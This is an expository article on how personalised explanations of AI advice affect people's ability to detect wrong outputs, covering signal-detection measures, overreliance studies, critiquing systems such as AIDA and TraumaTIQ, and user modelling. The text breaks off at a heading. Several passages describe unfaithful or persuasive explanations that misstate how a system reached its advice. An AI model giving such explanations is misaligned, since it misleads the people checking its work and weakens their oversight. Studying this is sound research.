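# Personalised explanations of AI advice and the detection of wrong outputs

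## What a tailored explanation is and how error detection is measured

Many AI systems recommend an answer to a person who makes the final decision, and give a reason for it. A personalised, or tailored, explanation is one that the system has fitted to the individual reader. Suppose an AI system recommends a dose of vancomycin, an antibiotic that leaves the body through the kidneys. The hospital pharmacist sees the patient's latest creatinine reading (a blood test of kidney function), the drug level the system predicts and the target range. The patient is told in two plain sentences that the kidneys are clearing the drug slowly, so a smaller dose will do. The recommended dose is the same for both readers. If the creatinine reading is three days out of date, the pharmacist may notice because the screen shows its date, which the patient's explanation leaves out.

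Clinicians ask for such reasons. In *Discrepancy between perceptions and acceptance of clinical decision support Systems*, a study of AI advice on vancomycin doses, participants said that a rationale for the recommended dose was one of the things that would make them more likely to follow it. One wanted to know the basis for an estimated overdose risk before changing a prescription. Making people more likely to follow advice is useful when the advice is right, but a rationale may not help them notice wrong advice. Whether it does depends on what experimenters measure.

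Advice is the answer, prediction or recommendation that the system gives to the person who decides. This includes a critiquing system's comments on a solution the user has already proposed. An explanation is whatever the system shows to indicate why it gave the advice, whether text, highlighted regions of an image, similar past cases or reasoning steps. *Explain to Decide* (Rogha, 2023), a review of how explanations affect decisions made with AI, collects several competing definitions of an explanation. In one of these, Gilpin and colleagues treat an explanation as the answer to a "why" question and score it on how well a human can understand it and how completely it describes the system's mechanics. A complete explanation of a deep neural network would list all its internal parameters and the mathematics that connects them. A pharmacist could not use such a list, so a usable explanation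 has to leave out most of the mechanics.

Tailoring is one way to decide what an explanation includes. The system chooses the explanation's content, detail or form based on a user model, which is stored or inferred information about what the user knows, wants or tends to do. The user model may contain only the job title on a login account, or it may be an estimate that the system revises after each exchange.

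### Wrong advice, wrong explanations and unfaithful explanations

Three things can go wrong in the vancomycin case. The advice can be wrong, meaning that the dose is too high or too low for the patient. The advice can be correct but the explanation wrong, as when the stated reason for a low dose is failing kidneys, but the kidneys are healthy and the dose is low because the patient is small. Or the explanation can be unfaithful, meaning that it misdescribes how the system reached the dose, even if every statement in it is true of the patient. For example, the system may display an accurate sentence about kidney function when it based the dose mainly on what earlier patients on that ward received.

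These faults can occur together or separately, and people need different methods to find them. A pharmacist can check the dose against a reference table and the stated reason against the patient's record. Neither check reveals whether the explanation is faithful, because the pharmacist cannot see the computation it describes. That requires testing the system, for instance by changing the kidney reading and seeing whether the dose changes. A faithful explanation can accompany a wrong dose, but it can be very useful to a checker because it shows the outdated reading that the system used.

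Experiments have isolated some of these faults. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) describes one by Morrison and colleagues, who asked people to identify birds with AI support and gave some of them explanations that contradicted the picture. The incorrect explanations lowered people's accuracy. Spitzer and colleagues got a similar result with text explanations of architectural styles, and their participants also did worse when they later worked alone. Both experiments measured the accuracy of decisions, so they cannot show whether people misunderstood the system or only changed how far they followed it.

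*Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) gives a medical example of the danger of unfaithful explanations: a doctor relies on flawed treatment advice because the explanation agrees with the doctor's understanding of the case, even though the AI model itself does not. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0* (2023) describes how users may reject correct advice because its explanation is inadequate, or accept wrong advice because its explanation is convincing. Accepting wrong advice is the particular risk of persuasive explanations, which give up some faithfulness to be more convincing or easier for the reader.

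### Detection, false rejection and sensitivity

The detection rate is the share of wrong advice that a user rejects. The false rejection rate is the share of correct advice that the user rejects. Overreliance is accepting wrong advice, so a user who detects 30% of wrong advice overrelies on the other 70%. A user can reach a detection rate of 100% by rejecting everything, so both rates are needed to show whether the user can tell wrong advice from correct advice.

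Both rates need a standard for what counts as wrong, which takes effort to establish in medicine. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, a simulation study of doctors who received safe and unsafe dose recommendations, found that doctors given identical information prescribed widely varying doses before they saw any AI advice. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* first piloted its six sepsis cases on other doctors and found 93% agreement with the safe and unsafe labels. Unlike someone answering a yes-or-no question, a doctor who rejects a wrong dose can still prescribe another wrong one. Most of the arithmetic below assumes only two options, so rejecting a wrong answer always yields the right one.

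Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed analysing this kind of checking with signal detection theory, a method that separates how well people can tell errors apart from how readily they report them. The ability to tell them apart is called sensitivity and has the symbol d':

d' = z(detection rate) − z(false rejection rate)

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. It gives 0 for 50%, about 0.84 for 80% and about −0.84 for 20%.

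In this model, each piece of advice arouses some degree of suspicion in the user. Wrong advice tends to arouse more than correct advice, but the levels overlap, so the user sets a threshold and rejects any advice that exceeds it. In the standard version, suspicion follows two bell curves of equal width, one for correct advice and one for wrong advice. The distance between their centres, measured in standard deviations, is d', and a value of 0 means the user cannot tell correct advice from wrong advice (*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, 2019). A user who becomes more trusting raises the threshold, which lowers the rates of both detection and false rejection but leaves d' unchanged.

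Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, measure the threshold separately, with a response bias c:

c = −½ [z(share of correct advice accepted) + z(share of wrong advice accepted)]

A negative c means that the user leans towards accepting advice whatever its quality, and a positive c means that the user leans towards rejecting it. Here d' is calculated from acceptances, whereas the formula above uses rejections, but the result is the same.

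Small experiments are a problem because z has no finite value at 0% or 100%. A participant who sees four wrong answers and catches none would have an infinitely low score. The usual remedy is to add 0.5 to each count and 1 to each total before calculating the rates. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) applies this correction to people's attempts to tell AI teammates from human ones.

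### An example with 100 cases

In a hypothetical task with two options and 100 cases, an AI system gives correct advice on 80 cases and wrong advice on 20. Users first work through these cases without explanations, then through a comparable set with explanations.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected, of 20 | 10 | 5 |
| Right answers rejected, of 80 | 16 | 4 |
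| Correct decisions, of 100 | 74 | 81 |
| Detection rate | 50% | 25% |
| False rejection rate | 20% | 5% |
| Sensitivity d' | about 0.84 | about 0.97 |
| Response bias c | about −0.42 | about −1.16 |

Accuracy rises by seven points while the detection rate halves. Sensitivity improves a little, but response bias changes much more, with users becoming more willing to accept answers. If sensitivity had stayed at 0.84 and only the threshold had moved, a false rejection rate of 5% would have meant about 4 detected errors and about 80 correct decisions. Greater willingness to accept therefore accounts on its own for roughly six of the seven extra correct decisions. Users who accepted every answer without looking would also have made 80 correct decisions.

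Now suppose a different explanation had left false rejections at 16 and raised detected errors from 10 to 15. Sensitivity would be about 1.52, a large improvement, and users would make 79 correct decisions. An evaluator who looked only at accuracy would still choose the previous explanation, even though users miss 15 of the 20 errors with it and only 5 with this one.

A real experiment produced the same pattern. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people with some experience of used cars to judge whether asking prices were reasonable. Each person saw 16 listings with advice from GPT-5.1, an OpenAI language model, and the researchers chose the pool of listings so that the advice was right in 75% of cases. One group saw only the model's overall verdict. Another also saw its separate verdicts from the photographs alone and the specifications alone,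 and a written explanation of each verdict. The group with the fuller display made more correct decisions, 66.9% against 61.8%, but rejected less of the wrong advice, 35.4% against 43.8%. Both groups would have made more correct decisions by accepting all the advice. Applying the formula to the pooled rates gives a d' of about 0.31 for the overall verdict alone and about 0.38 for the fuller display.

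The evidence that detection fell is weaker than the evidence that acceptance rose. Responses to correct advice differed clearly across the experiment's four groups, but the differences on wrong advice were small enough to be due to chance. When Mishra and colleagues analysed the two features separately, showing the photograph and specification verdicts lowered rejection of wrong advice from 41.9% to 35.8%, a difference that was barely statistically significant. Written explanations lowered it from 40.0% to 37.7%, which was not significant. The system did not adapt anything to the individual, so the experiment is evidence about explanations in general and did not test tailoring.

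Berger and colleagues re-analysed ten existing datasets to study discrimination across a broader range of tasks. Four of the datasets included explanations, in 16 variants, and covered skin cancer, fake hotel reviews, and the sentiment of beer and book reviews. The researchers found no clear overall pattern of better sensitivity with explanations than without.

Their figures also show how much a detection rate depends on which cases are counted. When people's own answer differed from wrong AI advice, they kept their own answer 80% of the time. That is about twice the rate in the car experiment, which counted all wrong advice, including advice on listings that participants would have misjudged unaided. The tasks also differ, so the two percentages aren't directly comparable.

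To measure how advice affects a person's judgement, researchers often ask for an answer first, then show the advice and allow a revision. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, found this procedure in 20 of the 22 studies they reviewed. It allows two further measures: how often people switch to correct advice after an initial mistake, and how often they keep a correct answer when the advice is wrong. The two can move in opposite directions. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included similar examples made people switch to correct advice more often than feature-based explanations did. However, people given examples kept their own correct answers less often than people given no explanation.

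### Why accuracy, trust and satisfaction cannot stand in for detection

Accuracy is an average of the two rates, weighted by how often the AI system is right and how often it is wrong. In the invented example, the system is right in 80 of the 100 cases and wrong in 20, so accuracy depends mostly on whether users accept correct advice. If the system were right only half the time and users behaved as they do in the table, accuracy would be 65% without explanations and 60% with them. Explanations improve accuracy only when the system is right in more than 62.5% of cases. An explanation that looks helpful in a trial may therefore do harm when the system is used on patients it handles less well.

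Accuracy also gives every mistake the same weight. With explanations, the users in the example reject 12 fewer right answers and accept 5 more wrong ones. If accepting a wrong dose does more than 2.4 times the harm of rejecting a right one, they are worse off with the explanations, despite their higher accuracy. Of the 22 studies Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 16 reported decision accuracy and 13 reported overreliance as a separate measure.

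The rate at which people follow advice is even less informative. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of a system that is right two-thirds of the time and users who follow it two-thirds of the time. Their accuracy is 100% if they reject only wrong answers, but 33.3% if they reject only right ones. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) therefore defines reliance as the probability of following the recommendation, and accounts separately for the losses that arise when people cannot tell cases apart.

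Changes in a prescription have the same limit, because they show that AI advice influences doctors but not whether doctors resist it when they should. In the intensive-care simulation, doctors changed their dose in 46% of trials after seeing the AI recommendation, but this figure combines safe and unsafe recommendations. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* compared the fluid doses that 86 intensive-care doctors chose for the same patients under different conditions. AI advice shifted the dose by an average of 90 ml an hour without an explanation and 85 ml an hour with one.

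People who report more trust in an AI tend to accept its advice more often, which is good only when the advice is right. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who reported relying more on the AI system followed its advice more often (a correlation of 0.43, where 1 would be a perfect match). In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024), a rating of how connected people felt to the AI, which included questions about trust, rose with both accuracy (0.26) and overreliance (0.22). A high score on that scale can therefore accompany good decisions overall as well as more missed errors. In *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (2024), where the explanations supported the system's answer even when it was wrong, people with higher trust performed worse.

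Satisfaction is also an unreliable measure of error detection. In the contrastive-explanations experiment, people who enjoyed the task more showed slightly more overreliance, with a correlation of only 0.1. Gaole He's dissertation *Towards Effective Human-AI Collaboration* (2025) reports that explanations by analogy and conversational explanations may both give people an illusion of understanding, which can lead to overreliance. A tailored explanation is meant to make the reasons easy for a particular reader to follow, so we should expect high ratings for clarity whether or not the advice is sound.

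Studies of tailored explanations also need to measure detection separately for each group of users. If tailoring leads pharmacists to reject 70% of wrong doses instead of 50%, and an equal number of patients shown the same doses to reject 30% instead of 50%, the pooled rate stays at 50%.

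## How critiquing systems comment on a user's own solution

In the vancomycin example, the AI system proposes a dose and the pharmacist decides whether to use it. With a critiquing system, or critic, the pharmacist enters a dose first and the program comments on it. The comment might be that the dose is high for this patient's kidneys, or that the creatinine reading is three days old. Connect Care's *Critiquing*, a glossary entry for clinicians, defines the approach as a computer evaluating a clinician's decision, then rating its appropriateness or suggesting an alternative.

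Research on recommender systems, which suggest things like restaurants and cameras, uses "critiquing" for the opposite exchange. The user critiques the system's suggestion, for instance by asking for something cheaper or closer to home, and the system uses the reply to choose its next suggestion. Such a request states a preference, so there is usually no error for either side to catch, whereas a doctor's plan and a program's comment on it can both be wrong.

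### From the user's solution to a comment

Irandoust (2006), in *Critiquing systems for decision support*, a survey for Canada's defence research agency, distinguishes critics by their use of the user's own solution as an input. An expert system applies rules drawn from human specialists to a description of a problem and returns its own answer. A critic takes both the description and the user's solution, and returns comments on that solution.

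ONCOCIN, a program for planning cancer treatment, began as an expert system, and its designers, Langlotz and Shortliffe, later turned it into a critic. Doctors complained most often about having to change or override the treatment it suggested. The designers saw that a doctor's plan might differ only slightly from the program's. They decided it might be better for the doctor to enter a plan first, and for the program to comment only when the difference was large enough to matter.

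Irandoust describes a general design for critiquing systems, taken from Barry Silverman's research on them. Suppose the pharmacist enters the patient's details and a vancomycin dose of 1,500 mg. An expert module, usually a set of rules, calculates its own dose, perhaps 1,000 mg. A differential analyser compares the two doses and records any difference above a set threshold. A dialogue generator then turns the record into a sentence for the pharmacist. Some systems also suggest a replacement, while others leave the correction to the user.

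If the threshold is low, the program flags harmless differences, and if it is high, the program fails to flag some dangerous doses. As with the user's own threshold of suspicion, moving it does not improve the ability to tell the two apart.

Silverman lists four faults that a critic can test for in the knowledge behind a solution. The knowledge may be ambiguous, be incomplete or contradict itself, lead to an unworkable plan, or disagree with the facts. A critic can test for one or all of these. Spelling and grammar checkers, for instance, find unclear and inconsistent writing but cannot tell whether a sentence makes sense. A solution that passes the tests may still be wrong, because they are meant to find weak points in the user's knowledge, not to prove the answer correct.

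TraumaTIQ critiques doctors' plans for the first phase of treating patients with multiple injuries. It works alongside TraumAID, an expert system that produces its own plan for the same patient. TraumaTIQ receives only the doctor's orders, so it has to infer the plan behind them. As Harvey explains in *Generating Coherent Messages in Real-time Decision Support*, it first looks for possible reasons for each action. It then evaluates them by their relevance to TraumAID's current plan and by the evidence from the doctor's other actions, and adds the best ones to its model of the doctor's plan. Finally, it compares the two plans and reports the differences that could seriously affect the patient's care.

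Judging a doctor's reasons by their relevance to TraumAID's plan is sensible when the doctor and the program broadly agree, but it could make an unusual purpose hard to recognise. If a doctor orders a scan for a reason outside TraumAID's plan, TraumaTIQ may criticise a plan the doctor never had. The doctor is well placed to spot this mistake if the comment makes clear what plan the program has assumed.

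TraumaTIQ looks for four kinds of difference: the doctor has left something out, done something unnecessary, done things in the wrong order or chosen the wrong procedure. *Integrating Text Plans for Conciseness and Coherence* reports an analysis of 5,361 comments the program made on actual trauma cases. They came in 753 sets averaging about seven comments, one set for each point in a case at which the program commented. Each comment was clear on its own, but within a set some comments overlapped or distracted from others, and some would have made more sense if they had referred to an earlier comment.

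*Natural Language Generation in Healthcare* reproduces one such set, four messages about a single missing chest x-ray. Two recommend taking the x-ray immediately, one to rule out air in the chest cavity and the other to rule out blood. The third is a warning not to explore the abdominal wounds until the x-ray is done, and the fourth recommends doing the x-ray first because it has a higher priority. A later program, TraumaGEN, merged them into one sentence. Besides saving reading time, merging may keep a hurried doctor from mistaking one error for four separate grounds for concern. For example, if the team has taken the x-ray but not entered it in the record, all four messages are wrong for the same reason.

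A critique depends on the user's solution, but the program can tailor it to the user only if it also has a user model. Without one, two pharmacists who enter the same dose for the same patient get the same comment. Sandra Carberry, in *CLiFF Notes*, edited by Stone and Levison (1995), proposed fitting TraumAID's messages to the doctor's credentials, so that the system would remind an experienced surgeon of a procedure but suggest it to a trainee. Irandoust found that almost no existing critiquing systems used a user model to adapt their comments.

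### Comparing solutions and looking for faults

Critics evaluate a solution in one of two ways. A comparative critic generates its own solution and reports where the user's differs, as in the vancomycin example above. An analytical critic checks the user's solution for known faults without generating its own.

Miller, who introduced the term "critic" for such programs in 1986, built ATTENDING, a comparative critic for anaesthetists. It breaks the anaesthetist's plan into goals and subgoals, then evaluates each from the top down against the output of its own solution generator. Miller concluded that a critic needs a narrow field, and next applied the technique to high blood pressure. He thought critics suited tasks in which the practitioner must keep a lot of information in mind, such as procedures, risks, side effects and costs.

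Comparison works poorly when a problem has several good solutions. Irandoust cites Robbins, who surveyed design critics, as warning that a comparative critic may object to a solution merely because it differs from the program's own. Gerhard Fischer, whose group built many of the early design critics, and his colleagues pointed out that such a critic may be unable to explain its objection. If the user's approach is fundamentally different, the program can state that its own solution achieves good results but cannot explain what is wrong with the user's. Users may respond by making their work more like the program's. This does little harm in training, where the program can be assumed to have more expertise than the student, but elsewhere it may discourage good alternatives or make users overconfident.

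JANUS, an analytical critic for kitchen design, has rules about undesirable spatial relationships between units such as the sink and the cooker. It comments when a layout breaks a rule, but its rules do not cover every problem a kitchen can have. An analytical critic for vancomycin dosing might have a rule that a creatinine reading must be less than a day old. Its comment would give the pharmacist a specific fact to check, without suggesting another dose that could sway their judgement.

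| | Comparative critic | Analytical critic |
|---|---|---|
| What the program works out | Its own solution | Whether the user's solution breaks any of its rules |
| What a comment means | The two solutions differ by more than the threshold | The user's solution breaks a rule |
| What silence means | The two solutions roughly agree | The program found none of the faults on its list |
| A typical wrong comment | An objection to a different but equally good solution | An objection based on a rule that lacks an exception |

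Users could easily misread a lack of comments. When a comparative critic has no comment, a separate calculation has reached much the same answer as the user, which is some evidence that the answer is right. A lack of comments from an analytical critic is usually weaker evidence, especially if the critic checks for only a few faults. A pharmacist who sees an empty comment box can't tell which type of critic produced it without knowing how the program works.

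Some designers combined the approaches. Rhein-Desel and Puppe proposed a medical critic that compares the doctor's diagnosis with the result of a standard diagnostic program and separately checks the diagnosis against a library of obvious mistakes. A critic for planners at the San Francisco Water Department commented on the user's plan and offered alternatives of its own. Its developers thought this useful where a decision is partly subjective and several approaches are valid.

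The structure of the task also limits what a critic can do. According to Miller, a program can look up its response in a table of rules if four conditions hold: each type of wrong answer can have its own rule, the standards for a good answer are few and objective, only one or two answers are correct, and each part of the task can be judged separately. Where many answers are acceptable, the critic has to weigh the risks and benefits of the alternatives. If the parts depend on one another, it has to judge the plan as a whole, which nobody had yet attempted according to Silverman's 1992 survey. For example, a high first dose of vancomycin may be right when lower doses follow, but a critic that checks each dose separately would flag it.

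### When a critic interrupts

An active critic monitors the user's work and comments as soon as it finds a problem, while a passive critic comments only when the user asks. *Embedding Computer-Based Critics* describes a study in which designers often called on a passive critic only when they thought they had finished. By then, repairing the design would have taken too much effort.

Active critics avoid that delay but break the user's concentration. Professional designers told Fischer's group that comments could arrive at the wrong moment and interfere with creative work. An interruption can also make users forget their current goals, which they then have to reconstruct. JANUS offered both modes, commenting as the user worked and critiquing the whole design on command. Fischer and colleagues concluded from their experience with Framer, a critic for the layout of program windows, that a critic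 should interrupt when a choice looks poor and later choices are likely to depend on it.

It is harder for a critiquing system to judge when to comment in a control room or cockpit than in a pharmacy, where the pharmacist marks the end of a decision by entering the dose. An operator dealing with a continuous stream of events never signals where one problem ends and the next begins, so the system has to infer which actions belong to which problem.

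Timing also affects how well the user can check the critic. A pharmacist who has finished calculating a dose can compare a comment with the whole calculation. A comment made halfway through makes errors easier to fix, but the pharmacist may adopt the program's suggestion and never complete an independent answer to check it against. Proactive critics, which give guidance before the user decides, carry the same risk.

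### How a critic works with incomplete knowledge

Analytical critics rely on the fact that finding one fault in a solution takes less knowledge than producing a complete one. A spelling checker, for example, can flag a misspelt word without being able to write the sentence. *Embedding Critics in Design Environments* describes critics as part of software that helps users design solutions themselves. Irandoust reports that one such critic, HYDRA, had only 24 rules and still helped both amateur and expert kitchen designers.

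A critic with incomplete knowledge misses a fault when it lacks the relevant rule, and criticises good work when it lacks an exception to a rule. Nakakoji and colleagues described a kitchen design critic that recommends putting the dishwasher to the right of the sink only if the user is not left-handed. Without that exception, the program would tell a left-handed cook to move a dishwasher that was already well placed. The cook could easily reject the comment, because she has information that the program lacks.

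A simulation by Kuilboer and colleagues (1998), which Irandoust describes, tested how much missing information matters in general practice. Human reviewers stood in for the critiquing program and commented on doctors' decisions using patient records. Over 87 visits they made 90 requests for further information, and the doctors supplied it for 64% of them. The reviewers then left 74% of their comments unchanged, altered the other 26% and added 15 new ones. Human reviewers can fill gaps from experience, which the software of the time may not have been able to do.

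Rhein-Desel and Puppe were less optimistic about medicine. They suggested that critiquing systems had failed to spread, although the idea was widely accepted, because the knowledge needed for critiquing is so complex in vague fields. According to Irandoust, a critic can work in a vague field as long as people solve problems there by satisfying constraints. A kitchen plan, for example, has to meet many separate requirements, and a program can be useful by checking a few of them, whereas partial knowledge helps less in diagnosis.

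A critic's rules can be wrong as well as incomplete. Silverman and Wenig (1993), in *Engineering expert critics for cooperative systems*, warned that systems for collecting expert knowledge often assume that the expert is unbiased. If the expert is biased, the bias enters the knowledge base and may cause problems for years. Human engineers who interview experts may not catch the bias, since they may share it.

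### The AIDA experiments

AIDA, the Antibody Identification Assistant, was one of the few early critiquing systems to undergo a controlled test with practitioners on real tasks. Before a blood transfusion, a laboratory has to find out whether the patient's blood contains antibodies that would attack the donor's red cells. A medical technologist tests the patient's serum against sample cells with known surface markers, sees which samples react, and works out which antibodies would produce that pattern.

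AIDA checks this work in five ways. It looks for steps that the technologist should not have taken and for steps left out. It checks that the technologist has followed the full protocol, which requires independent evidence to rule out every antibody that the tests have not confirmed. It also checks that the answer fits the data, leaving no reactions unexplained, and that it is plausible given how common each antibody is.

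*The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)* (Guerlain, Smith and colleagues, 1995) reports an experiment in which one group of medical technologists used the critic on four cases and another group worked on them with no decision support. The group with the critic misdiagnosed significantly less often (p < 0.000005). The p-value does not indicate how large the reduction was.

That is strong evidence that AIDA helped technologists avoid or correct their own errors. In one of the four cases, AIDA's knowledge was not fully adequate. The group with the critic tended to do better there too, but Guerlain and colleagues describe this only as a trend, so it supports a much weaker conclusion than the overall result. They contrast this trend with the difficulty people usually have recovering when a partly automated system reasons badly.

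Even a clear improvement on that case would not show that the technologists had caught AIDA's errors. A program with inadequate knowledge of a case can still make some correct comments, for instance about a skipped step, and these could lower the misdiagnosis rate even if users believed every wrong comment. AIDA could also have made no comment where it lacked the relevant knowledge. To calculate a detection rate, an experimenter would have to record each wrong comment and the technologist's answer before and after it.

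A user's misdiagnosis rate can fall even if the user never detects a critic's mistakes. In a hypothetical example, a technologist works through 100 cases with two possible answers each and gets 80 right. A critic objects to 16 of the 20 wrong answers and 8 of the 80 right ones. If the technologist changes the answer after every objection, 16 wrong answers become right and 8 right answers become wrong. The misdiagnosis rate falls from 20% to 12%, although the technologist has caught none of the critic's 8 wrong objections. The 12 remaining errors are those 8 cases and the 4 wrong answers that the critic missed, so a technologist who always follows the critic is exactly as accurate as the critic.

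A more independent technologist might resist 4 of the 8 wrong objections but also ignore 2 of the 16 correct ones. The misdiagnosis rate would then be 10%, a change of only two points, even though the technologist now catches half of the wrong objections instead of none. A trial of ordinary size could easily miss a change that small.

Irandoust also describes a comparison between the critic and a version in which the computer did the task itself. Where the computer's knowledge was adequate, users of both made similar numbers of errors. On a case where it was inadequate, misdiagnosis rose by 29% among users of the automated version. Irandoust cites the 1995 paper for this, but that paper's abstract describes a control group with no support, so the figure rests on Irandoust's account. The figure could mean 29 percentage points or 29% of the original rate.

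An earlier report by Guerlain (1993) found the same disadvantage for a partly automated system at every level of user competence, and explained it differently for each. Technologists who had never learned the computer's strategy could not tell that it was unsuitable for the case. Those who used a similar strategy may have misjudged what the computer knew, because they did not get the critic's regular comments. Those whose knowledge matched the computer's may have relied on it too much. These explanations came after the results, and the comparison does not test them separately.

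The comparison addresses wrong advice more directly than the 1995 experiment does, since both groups worked with a computer whose knowledge was inadequate. It suggests that people are safer when the program comments on their work than when it does the work for them. It doesn't show why, because the critic's users differed from the others both in solving the case themselves and in receiving comments as they went. It also doesn't show how often wrong comments misled the critic's users.

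### What the user can check a critique against

Guerlain and colleagues argued that doing the task gives people a basis for judging the computer's reasoning. A technologist who has worked through a case already has an answer, so they can see any disagreement with the program. They have also looked at the individual test results and have reasons for ruling each antibody in or out, so when the program flags a step, they can re-examine their reason for it. Over many cases, they can also learn from these disagreements where the program tends to be wrong.

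AIDA's plausibility check, for example, treats anti-E alone (an antibody against a marker called E) as a suspicious answer for an Rh-negative patient, because that combination is very rare. A technologist who correctly identifies one of these rare cases would see a comment that the answer is improbable, and could then go back to the results. If the samples that carry E reacted, the others did not, and there is good evidence against every other antibody, the results support the answer despite its rarity. A technologist given only a different answer by an automated system would have to do all of that work from the beginning.

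The same comment could lead the technologist to abandon the right answer. Its claim about rarity is true, and a literature search would confirm it, but the comment wrongly applies it to a patient who is an exception. A technologist who was already unsure may think they misread a faint reaction, and that changing the answer is safer than ignoring a warning and being wrong. In the datasets that Berger and colleagues re-analysed, people whose own answer differed from wrong AI advice followed that advice in about one case in five, though those systems gave answers instead of critiques.

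Having a solution to defend can also make people reject correct comments. Irandoust cites experiments by Klaczynski and colleagues in which people accepted information with little scrutiny when it supported their beliefs, but analysed it closely and often found ways to refute it when it threatened them. If users treat critiques in the same way, they will scrutinise wrong objections but may also explain away correct ones.

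The general practitioners in Kuilboer's simulation sometimes agreed that a comment was relevant but strongly disagreed with what it said. The researchers could not tell whether the doctors disliked being advised or had good grounds for disagreeing. This matters for error detection because a doctor who rejects a comment has either caught the critic's mistake or kept one of their own. In an observational study by Sumner and colleagues, experienced designers often explained their decisions when they disagreed with a critic. If users wrote such explanations down, someone else could at least judge who was right.

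Working out the answer first is least useful as a check when the user and the critic make the same mistake, because no disagreement prompts the user to look again. If the experts who supplied AIDA's rules had a misconception about some antibody, a technologist with the same misconception would enter a wrong answer and get no criticism from AIDA. Klaczynski's results suggest that the technologist would then accept the answer without checking it again.

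## How a system judges what a user knows and chooses what to explain

A critic that comments on vancomycin doses receives an example of the pharmacist's work every time it runs. It could use these examples to estimate what the pharmacist knows, but few early critics did this. Irandoust gives practical reasons. A user model makes a critic harder and more expensive to build, and developers never finish improving the model because its information is uncertain and has to stay consistent as it changes. But Mastaglio, the first researcher to discuss user models for critics, thought critics needed some way to adapt, so that they would not repeat the same messages and could allow for differences in skill and preference.

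A system needs both an accurate estimate of what the user knows and a good rule for choosing what to explain, because a flaw in either can lead it to give the user the wrong explanation.

### Kinds of user model

The simplest way to find out what users know is to ask them. *Customized Explanations Using Causal Knowledge* (Wallis and Shortliffe, 1982) described a prototype medical program whose users rated their own expertise from 1 to 10. They could change the rating during a session, and the program adjusted its next explanation. Mastaglio called a system adaptable if the user changes its behaviour, as in this program, and adaptive if the system changes its own behaviour based on what it observes or infers.

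A system can also assign each user a type. GUIDON, a program for teaching medical students, had four: beginner, advanced, practitioner and expert. The UNIX Consultant, which helped people use the UNIX operating system, sorted both users and commands into types and chose its answer based on the combination. Assigning a type takes very little information, sometimes only a job title. However, Schneider and Handali (2019) warn in *Personalized Explanation for Machine Learning* that sorting people into experts and non-experts may be crude, because expertise has several dimensions. For example, a kidney specialist may understand a creatinine reading but not how the dosing software predicts drug levels.

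A more detailed model records knowledge item by item. Paris took this approach in *Tailoring Object Descriptions to a User's Level of Expertise* with TAILOR, a 1988 program that describes devices such as telephones and disk drives. Its user model lists the devices the user knows and records whether the user understands basic concepts such as electricity. Paris defines knowing a device as knowing that it exists, what it is for and how its parts work together. Someone can therefore count as an expert on disk drives and a novice on everything else.

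Silverman proposed a similar overlay model for critics, which marks the parts of the system's own knowledge that the user also has. An overlay cannot represent anything the user knows that the system doesn't. If a pharmacist knows that a nurse took the blood sample just after dialysis, which temporarily lowers creatinine, the model cannot record that fact, even though it might expose a wrong dose. A simple overlay also treats a mistaken belief as a gap, so it cannot distinguish a user who is confidently wrong about a drug from one who has never heard of it.

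Kass and Finin (1988), in *The Need for User Models in Generating Expert System Explanations*, argued that good explanations require a model of each user when users differ in their knowledge, goals, plans or preferences. The information for such a model can be hard to get. Schneider and Handali distinguish explicit collection, where the system gathers data about the user for this purpose, from implicit collection, where it uses data it already holds, such as product reviews on a shopping site. Explicit collection requires effort from the user, and either kind can intrude on privacy, especially if the model includes sensitive data such as an IQ score.

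Systems can also infer from one piece of behaviour what else a person is likely to know. Wallis and Shortliffe suggested that a doctor who knows the detailed biochemistry of one hormone probably knows that of others. They also suggested that if a user asks about something the program had assumed they knew, the program should correct its model of the user before answering. They described both ideas as desirable, but their experiments focused on fitting the explanation to a stated level of knowledge.

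### Inferring expertise from a technical term

Suppose 30% of the people who use a vancomycin dosing system are experts and the rest are novices. A user types a question that correctly uses the term "trough level", the concentration of the drug in the blood just before the next dose. If 80% of experts and 20% of novices would use the term correctly, Bayes' rule gives the probability that this user is an expert:

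P(expert | term) = (0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.24 / 0.38 ≈ 0.63

Out of 100 users, 24 experts and 14 novices use the term. A system that switches to the expert version when the probability that a user is an expert reaches 0.6 will switch for all 38 of them, including the 14 novices (37%). It will also leave 6 experts with the novice version because they didn't use the term. That makes 20 mistakes, compared with 30 if the system gave everyone the novice version.

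The result depends heavily on the assumed share of experts. If a hospital opens the same system to patients and the share of experts falls to 10%, the probability that a user is an expert after one correct use of the term is only about 0.31. A system still set to 30% would continue to switch users after one correct use, and 69% of those it switched would be novices.

More evidence helps, though often less than the calculation implies. If a second technical term had the same rates and were independent of the first, correct use of both would raise the probability to 0.87, but if the system required both, about 11 of the 30 experts would get the novice version. Technical terms are rarely independent, however. The second term adds little evidence if a patient learned both from the same nurse during months of treatment, or if a worried relative pasted both in from a laboratory report.

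The threshold should depend on how much harm each mistake does. A threshold of 0.6 treats giving a novice the expert version as 1.5 times as bad as giving an expert the novice version, since 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5. A developer who wants to help people catch wrong advice would need to know how each mistake affects their ability to check the advice, rather than how much it annoys them.

*User-Tailored Hypermedia Explanations* describes how a system can monitor the user's reaction to an explanation and try again if the user seems dissatisfied, instead of building a resource-intensive user model. This should work fairly well for a novice who receives the expert version, because people usually notice when they cannot understand something. But an expert who receives the novice version can read it easily, and may not realise that the system has left out the figures they would have checked.

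### Why self-assessment misleads

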